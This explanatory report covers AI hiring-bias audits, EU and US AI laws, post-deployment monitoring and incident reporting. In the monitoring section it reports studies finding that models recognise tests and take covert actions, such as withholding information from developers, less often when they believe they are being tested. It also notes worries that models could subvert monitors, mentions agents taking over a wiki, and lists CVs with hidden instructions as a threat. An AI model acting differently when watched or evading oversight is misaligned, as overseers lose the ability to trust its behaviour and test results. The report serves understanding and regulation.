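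These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two firms using the same software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders cannot see which duties a firm has. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing report does not establish whether the employer complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

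Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is a suspiciously good result. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths guideline, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a bad audit, once posted, could become evidence in a much larger discrimination suit.

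Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and 9 out of 386 comes from what the two studies counted. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, at least one will do so 46% of the time. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

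Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered those with complete data. Suppose that, besides the 200 men and 150 women in the example, 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 33/200, or 16.5%, and their ratio would be 0.55. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 83/200, or 41.5%. Women would then be the most-selected group, and the men's ratio would fall to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published ratios and found that 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. These bounds are extreme, since the applicants with missing data will rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the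 same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits provided almost no information about the tool. The law allows an auditor to use artificial test data if there are too few real applicants, and one audit used scores from a random-number generator. An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because no group can be selected more often than the most-selected one.

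The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

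Researchers already knew that the 32 companies had published audits, so even the state's review could not detect employers that had published nothing. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department refused to look for violations beyond complaints or to study why it receives so few. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but they are reporting the department's own decisions. Without a proactive search, the city will keep inspecting mainly the employers that tried to comply.

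### Language models that screen applicants

A New York audit compares real applicants, who differ in education and experience as well as in sex and race. Experiments can isolate the effect of perceived sex or race by changing only the name on a CV. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that three language models used to match CVs to job descriptions favored CVs with names associated with white people in 85% of tests. Later experiments have found biases in different directions.

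In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five commercial and open models score about 361,000 made-up CVs for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than equally qualified white men. These modest gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points, which still affects many people over thousands of applications.

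*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that an instruction not to discriminate removed bias in simple hiring tests, but failed when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and a demand for high selectivity. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap to under 2.5% by finding and neutralising the directions in the model's internal calculations that represent race and sex.

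Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current tools. The sensitivity to context is more likely to last, and it weakens the case for pooled audits. If one employer's prompt produces a bias that another's doesn't, the bias may not show up in their combined data. An auditor would learn more by running the employer's own prompt on pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, which also avoids the problem of missing demographic data.

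A human reviewer may not correct an AI tool's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without the AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them up to about 90% of the time.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models favour CVs they wrote themselves. In simulations, candidates who wrote their CVs with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. An audit under Local Law 144 would not detect this unfairness, because it compares outcomes only by race and sex.

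### The EU's duties on data

The EU AI Act addresses bias mainly through its data requirements. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These duties apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

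Unlike New York's rule, Article 10 doesn't prescribe a calculation. A provider could choose to test for equal false-negative rates without reporting the impact ratio, or report only the impact ratio. The focus on data also fits some tools badly. If the provider of a high-risk system doesn't train a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data. A firm that builds a CV-ranking tool by prompting someone else's language model may be in this position, and would then have to use its test data to find any bias from the model or the prompt.

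To test for bias, a provider needs to know which groups people belong to, but EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias by sex or age is legally easier. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026, allows providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to find and correct bias. It gives the same permission to deployers of these systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, but does not require them to look for bias.

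The conditions are strict. The organisation must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data (replace names with codes), limit and record access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A provider whose model later drifts may therefore have to collect the data again.

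Another condition is that the organisation must not pass the sensitive data to other parties or let them access it, which may hinder independent audits. A New York-style auditor needs this kind of data, and an employer that knows its applicants' ethnicity might not be allowed to share it with the tool's provider, who could fix the model. A contractor that handles data strictly on the organisation's behalf may not count as another party, but the article is unclear on this. The auditor could also send its test program to the organisation and receive only the totals.

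### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado went further than New York or the EU by passing the first general American law against discrimination by AI. The act covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education, health care and similar matters. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in outcomes as well as deliberate unequal treatment. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and offer people an explanation and an appeal after an adverse decision. A company that took the steps listed in the act would be presumed to have used reasonable care.

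The act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and in April 2026 xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it violated free speech and was too vague. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. The department argued that the act would push companies to discriminate in order to equalise outcomes. It also objected that the act exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and so, in its view, allowed some kinds of discrimination while banning others.

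In May 2026, before any court had decided these questions, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, they must explain the system's role and let the person correct wrong data and ask for human review.

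These rights help a person whose CV the software misread, but they do much less against a bias that shows up only in statistics. A rejected woman in the example could learn that the tool had given her a low score and ask for a human review, but she could not see that it had selected 22% of the women and 30% of the men. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still covers such a gap, though someone has to discover it first.

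### Neutrality as a different idea of fairness

The federal government has its own fairness requirement for AI, which concerns viewpoints rather than outcomes for groups. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles: they should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as model cards and usage policies.

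The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. Few people would defend those pictures as accurate, but neutrality is much harder to define on questions where people disagree about facts as well as values. One possible test is to give a model matching requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a tax cut, and compare the quality of the answers and the number of refusals. This can reveal unequal treatment, but someone still has to decide which positions count as opposites and whether both deserve equally strong support.

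A model can satisfy this requirement and still fail a bias audit. For example, it might write equally good essays for both political parties but select fewer women. The requirement and the audit can also conflict directly, because the order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of ideological bias. If a vendor trained its model to produce more balanced shortlists in order to remove a bias, a federal buyer could conclude that the vendor had added one.

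### Whether the law should require equal outcomes

American employment law already imposes a limited duty to avoid discriminatory outcomes, called disparate-impact liability. It dates back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

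A claim now has three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. An impact ratio of 0.73 can therefore support the first step, but an employer with a good tool may still win.

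The Office of Legal Counsel argues that this kind of liability encourages the discrimination it is meant to prevent, because nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group and employers protect themselves by monitoring and adjusting their racial balance. This is a fair criticism of numerical targets. In the CV example, the employer could reach the four-fifths line by advancing any three additional women, without learning what was wrong with the tool. The opinion concludes that disparities should matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. Tests and similar procedures would be presumed to be related to the job, and an employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

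Former EEOC leaders reject this reading, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has long applied the bans on unequal treatment and on unjustified unequal effects side by side. They also criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

The best argument for a duty about outcomes in AI is that intent to discriminate is usually absent. A model trained on a company's past decisions can reproduce old discrimination that nobody there now wanted or even knows about. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, most biased models would be beyond its reach, and a company would be better off not testing for bias, since a court could hold what it might learn against it. Presuming that a selection tool is related to the job also makes more sense for a written exam than for a model with millions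 of learned rules that no one has read.

The EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Disparate impact liability comes from a statute, which an agency cannot repeal, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparities.

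A related federal change could affect New York. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers (EEOC, 2026), and in December it voted 2–1 to do so (Hsu, 2026). Local Law 144 defines its groups as the categories that employers must report on the federal form used for this reporting. The city may need to write its own list; otherwise, employers could argue that there are no longer any groups to audit.

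A duty to search for better alternatives would avoid much of the dispute over quotas, because the employer would only have to choose the less discriminatory of two tools that work equally well, not reach any ratio. Such a search was difficult when it meant developing a new written exam, but a developer can train dozens of versions of a model and compare their accuracy and selection rates in a few days. The third step of an American claim already allows for this search but leaves it to the rejected applicant, who has no access to the model, and the Office of Legal Counsel would make the applicant's burden heavier still. It would make more sense to ask the provider to run the comparison before release and keep the results.

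## Monitoring models in use and reporting incidents

A bias audit or security test describes a system at the time of the test, but employers may use the same tool for years while the applicants, the jobs and the underlying model change. Providers therefore also need to monitor their systems in use, and several laws now require them to do so and to report serious failures.

### Why testing before release is not enough

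A model's inputs may change after deployment. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients in a way that no test in 2019 could have covered, and the model was raising false alarms.

A language model's outputs may vary even when the input stays the same, because the model usually picks each word partly at random. If a CV-ranking tool misreads a certain kind of CV once in 1,000 attempts, a small test will probably miss the error, but a job site that processes 50,000 of these CVs a day will get about 50 errors.

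People also find new uses for deployed models. The provider of a general chatbot may have tested it thoroughly on office correspondence but never on job applications, yet an employer can still paste in 300 CVs and ask for the best ten.

The fourth reason is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 and people reached 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Current models are more capable and may do better.

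Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that recognising a test affects how models behave. Models took covert actions, such as withholding information from their developers, less often when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a model will behave on real tasks. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test.

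### What practitioners find difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what makes monitoring hard in practice. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 developers, deployers, evaluators and academics. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers by theme. This method identifies the problems specialists notice but does not measure how common they are.

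The report divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table apply them to a CV-ranking tool.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of suitable applicants it rejects |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Downtime, files that fail to load |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | How often recruiters overrule it |
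| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | CVs with hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Whether applicants received notice |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people widely? | Whether many employers reject the same people |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them. Participants mostly knew what they wanted to measure about functionality but lacked good methods, while for compliance they were often unsure what to look for.

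Some problems affected every category. Participants knew of no trusted standards for monitoring, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Developers rarely see how customers use their models, and customers rarely have access to the models' internals. Logs are scattered across several companies' computers. Staff sometimes use private AI accounts for work, which their employer can't monitor. Monitoring also costs money, and companies have little incentive to share what they find.

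Participants also worried that models could subvert monitoring. A model that behaves differently during tests might also do so when it detects a monitor, so monitoring reduces the problem of test awareness but does not remove it.

### From a log entry to a correction

The employer with the CV-ranking tool would start by having the software log the time, the model and prompt versions, the file, the score and the recruiter's decision for each CV. Without the versions, nobody can reproduce the result later. Logs also contain personal data, which limits what a company may keep.

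Recruiters can't check every entry, so they reread some of them. They need a random sample to estimate the tool's overall error rate and a separate sample of suspicious cases to find particular faults. Including the suspicious cases in the estimate would make the tool look worse than it is.

The recruiters then compare the error rate with a baseline, such as the rate in the tests before release. Suppose 5% of the tool's rejections were wrong in those tests. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the recruiters would have to reread about 180 randomly chosen rejections. A small employer may not have that many in a month. The tool's provider could pool data from many employers, but might then miss a fault that affects only one of them.

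The employer can also run a fixed set of old CVs through the tool every night. Because these CVs never change, any shift in the scores beyond the usual random variation must come from the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. This check is especially useful if the tool relies on another company's model, which that company may update with little notice.

When a measurement crosses a threshold, the software alerts a named person. The threshold is a compromise between missing real problems and raising false alarms, because staff who get false alarms every day soon stop reading the alerts. To investigate, an engineer can run recent CVs through the old and new versions of the model. If both versions do badly, the job or the applicants have probably changed. If only the new version does badly, the update is the likely cause.

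The provider can then restore the old version, change the prompt, retrain the model or withdraw the tool. These steps do not help applicants the tool has already rejected by mistake. If the employer has kept its logs long enough, it can use them to find these applicants and reconsider their applications.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

Checking for errors takes people and time, so many organisations also watch for changes in the inputs, which software can do automatically. Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) for this purpose with credit scores. An analyst divides the inputs into categories and calculates

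PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of inputs in a category, a is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors in each term have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different categories cannot cancel out.

Suppose that when the provider tested the CV tool, 50% of applicants had less than five years' experience, 30% had five to fifteen years, and 20% had more. This month the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%.

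| Experience | Expected (e) | Actual (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| 5 to 15 years | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 15 years | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |

The PSI is the sum of the products, about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher is a major shift. These limits do not adjust for the number of applicants.

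Chance alone can produce a high PSI in a small sample. With three categories, a large baseline and no real change, the probability that the PSI of n applicants exceeds t is about e^(−nt/2), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. The PSI therefore exceeds 0.1 by chance about 8% of the time with 50 applicants, and practically never with 500. If the employer tracks 20 unrelated characteristics this way among 50 applicants a week, it will get at least one false alarm in about four weeks out of five.

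A real change may be harmless too. The employer in the example may have advertised more senior posts. A PSI of 0.14 is a reason to reread some CVs from experienced applicants, since testing included relatively few of them, but it doesn't show that the tool ranks them badly.

### Failures that input checks miss

Suppose the shares stay at exactly 50%, 30% and 20%, but the company moves from selling in person to selling online, and different kinds of people now do the job well. The PSI is zero, even though the tool's rankings have become worse. The index also doesn't measure changes in characteristics that nobody tracks. For example, applicants may have started to write their CVs with AI, so polished writing no longer distinguishes candidates.

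The most direct way to detect such failures is to compare the tool's predictions with what happened, but the outcome is often known only later. The employer may need perhaps a year to learn how good a new salesperson is. A hospital may discover that an X-ray judged clear showed an early tumour only when the patient comes back with symptoms. Rao and colleagues describe the lack of reliable correct answers as a major barrier to monitoring.

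An employer eventually finds out about the bad candidates its hiring tool selected, but never about the good ones it rejected. The tool could therefore reject a growing number of suitable people while the record of those hired still looked excellent. One remedy is to interview a small random share of the applicants the tool rejects. With 5,000 rejections, interviewing 2% would take 100 extra interviews and show how many good candidates the tool is missing. A hospital could similarly ask a second doctor to read a random sample of the scans its tool marked as clear.

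Some harms are too small to see in any single case. If a hiring tool takes two points off every woman's score, neither an applicant nor a recruiter could detect this from one result. Only a comparison between groups would reveal it, so employers need to repeat the calculations of a bias audit while the tool is in use.

### Detecting abuse

Providers also need to watch for users who misuse a system that is working normally, for instance to write fraudulent emails or plan a cyberattack. Abuse detection usually starts with software that flags suspicious exchanges. A single exchange is often ambiguous, so the provider looks at the whole account.

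Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent exchanges. If the provider investigated every account with at least one flag in 50 exchanges, it would investigate nearly 5% of its innocent users. If it waited for three flags, that share would fall to about one in 50,000. An abuser who sends ten harmful requests, each with a 50% chance of detection, would still get at least three flags about 95% of the time.

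This calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but in practice they are not. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day will trigger many false flags, and a careful criminal will spread the requests over several accounts. Providers can link those accounts through shared payment details or near-identical prompts, and a person should review the evidence before anyone loses access. Even then, the user's purpose may remain unclear. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, cannot establish what users intend.

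### Models that anyone can download

All these methods need access to the system in use. One workshop participant called models with published weights "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Anyone can run a copy of such a model on their own computer, and the developer receives no logs, can't suspend an abusive user and can't force anyone to install a correction.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer can still search public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse, invite users to report problems, and publish corrected versions. Companies that host the model for others can monitor their own customers. These measures mostly reach people who are not trying to hide, so the developer has more reason to test thoroughly before release.

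Although it is hard to see what everyone else does with a downloaded model, an honest deployer can find its own copy easier to monitor. A hospital that runs one on its own computers controls the logs, and the model stays the same until the hospital changes it. An employer that builds a hiring tool on such a model can rerun old CVs through exactly the same version years later.

### Monitoring and reporting under the AI Act

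Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. Providers describe their approach in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

The Commission originally had to set a template for these plans by February 2026. The European Union has replaced that duty with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of hiring tools three months before the high-risk rules apply to them. The change lets companies fit monitoring to their products but makes plans harder for inspectors to compare.

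When monitoring reveals serious harm, the provider must report it. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers any incident or malfunction of a high-risk system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
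- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of the law that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

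The provider must also investigate and correct the fault, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. It would be safer to switch the system off and keep a copy of the model and its logs before working on a repair. An engineer may be inclined to retrain the model and clear the logs first, which could make the causes harder to analyse.

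The European Commission was supposed to explain these duties by August 2025 and published a draft that September. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats indirect harm broadly. If a doctor misses a disease because software has wrongly classified the patient as low-risk, the software counts as a cause. For fundamental rights, however, the draft limits reporting to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, a limit that Article 73 itself does not contain. It gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. One unfairly rejected applicant would not be enough. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

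Under the same draft, a deployer that discovers a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. A small employer that bought its hiring tool from a company that has since closed might not expect to take on these duties.

A provider normally reports an incident to the national authority where it occurred. If the AI Office supervises the system, as it does for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, the provider reports to the Office instead. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. A bank might report a failure of its credit software under financial rules, but report under the AI Act if the software systematically refused loans to people from minority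 neighbourhoods. Makers of medical devices likewise report injuries under medical-device law.

The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 formally began to apply in August 2026, but it probably has little effect until December 2027, when the rules that define which systems are high-risk start to apply. The exemption for older systems also covers monitoring and reporting, so the provider of a hiring tool already on the market by that date may never have to report a serious incident under Article 73.

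### Reporting rules for the largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (ALLAI, 2025), five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report covers the sequence of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action.

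AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the Code counts the theft of model weights as a serious incident, even if the thief has not yet used them. The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Near misses can lead a provider to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. This is sensible, because a near miss can reveal the same weakness as an accident before anyone gets hurt.

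It is still uncertain when companies must formally report an incident. Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to report its agents' takeover of a little-used German wiki. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that a more serious incident in July was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, to encourage companies to report in doubtful cases.

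California's SB 53 has a narrower trigger, the "critical safety incident", which covers four cases: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. California therefore requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas under the European Code the theft alone is enough. New York's RAISE Act will use a similar definition from January 2027 but set a much shorter reporting deadline.

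| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Latest first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority, or AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory with a systemic-risk model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
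| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Office within New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

### One emergency call under four rules

Suppose a French emergency centre uses software that sorts calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. A software firm built the product on a language model from a Californian company that has signed the Code, and first sold the product in January 2028. On 6 March 2028, the software ranks a call about chest pain as non-urgent. The ambulance arrives late and the caller dies.

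The centre reviews the call on 8 March and suspects the software. Under the Commission's draft, the centre has until 9 March to tell the software firm, which then has to report to the French authority under Article 73. The ten-day limit runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident, so a cautious firm would count from 8 March and report by 18 March. The firm can report what it knows and add the cause later.

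The firm's engineers replay the call and find that only the latest version of the language model makes the mistake. They tell the Californian company on 14 March. Under the Code, that company must report to the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved, so its deadline is 24 March. The two reports complement each other because the firm knows how the software handled the call and the company knows what changed in the model.

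Neither American law would require a report. The model made an error, but nobody lost control of it or stole it, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. Both laws would require a report if the model had been working as an agent, had escaped its developer's control and had shut down the centre's telephone lines, causing the death. The company would have 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if more people were in imminent danger. In Europe, the two-day limit might apply, but only if the disruption was irreversible. The Commission's draft recommends sending an initial report if it is still unclear whether the disruption was irreversible.

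### How much goes unreported

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident may never start for a company that doesn't look for incidents. Article 72 partly addresses this by making monitoring compulsory, but experience with medical devices suggests that many failures will still go unreported.

In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard about less than 1% of the medical device problems that occurred in hospitals. Serious problems were less likely to reach the FDA than minor ones. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990.

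Compulsory reporting has not solved the problem for AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. Some of the others may be safe or little used, but the system was designed for events such as a broken part or an injured patient. If software gradually becomes less accurate, there may never be a single event for a doctor to report.

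Public incident databases can fill some of the gap, because anyone can read them and they cover products outside these laws. The OECD, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have all supported or run one. Rao and colleagues report that each database uses its own criteria and that practitioners think the recorded incidents depend heavily on news coverage. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is therefore more likely to appear than a hiring tool that quietly rejects older applicants. A rise in entries may also reflect only growing interest among journalists, rather than more incidents.

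Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed. If one database has 200 incidents, another has 150 and 30 appear in both, the second contains 15% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains about 15% of all incidents, the total is about 1,000 (150/0.15), and the two databases together have recorded only 320. This method assumes that the databases are independent. AI incident databases often draw on the same news stories, so they overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low.

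Authorities could look for missing reports more directly. If 40 hospitals use the same software and only one reports incidents, that hospital may have been unlucky, or the other 39 may not be checking for them. An inspector could take a random sample of logged cases from a few of those 39 and check what happened to the patients.

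## External audits and enforcement

Under most of the rules described so far, the company that builds or uses a model also tests it and writes the report. An outsider who checks that report needs independence from the company, enough access to find errors, and some power to act if the company refuses to cooperate. Few people who now check AI models have all three.

### Who checks, and who pays them

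The EU AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems in the listed areas, including hiring, assess themselves. The provider of a CV-ranking tool reviews its own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the product. The provider knows the tool better than any outsider could, but also wants to sell it. A false declaration can lead to a fine, but only if an authority asks for the documents and finds the problem.

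Many medical devices need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the Act, a notified body gets the training and test data, can run its own tests, and can examine the trained model if other checks can't establish whether it complies. The manufacturer can't sell the device without the notified body's certificate, but it also picks the notified body and pays its fees. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body was approving its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, and the company hid the silicone before they arrived.

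Government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't depend on developers' fees and may have classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. They mostly test models by agreement, so a developer can decline or offer less access than the evaluators want. Even the European Commission relied on agreement in June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission had just reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to the company's Mythos model, which had been causing concern in Washington and Brussels since April.

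A private auditor sees only what its contract with the client allows. This is true of New York City's bias audits, and some employers there paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

| Who checks | Independence | Access | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | None | Complete | Not needed |
| Notified body | Provider chooses and pays; a state authority supervises | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | Can refuse a certificate |
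| Government evaluator | Independent of the provider's money | By agreement | Usually none |
| Private auditor | Provider chooses and pays | By contract | None, except to refuse to sign |
| Regulator, such as the AI Office | Independent of the provider's money | Documents, interfaces, source code | Fines and orders |

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who pays for it. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the plants in their study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true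 figure was above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

A law on AI audits could copy this by having providers pay into a fund that pays auditors assigned by a regulator. The benefit might be smaller than for pollution audits, because a second inspector can repeat a smoke measurement and compare it with a numerical limit, whereas AI rules often have no such limit.

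### What an auditor can see

At the lowest level of access, often called black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's outputs. The auditor of a CV-ranking tool, for example, submits CVs and reads the scores, as any customer could. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain a copy. A third kind of access, which can accompany either, is to the training data, code, internal test results, and the staff who worked on the model.

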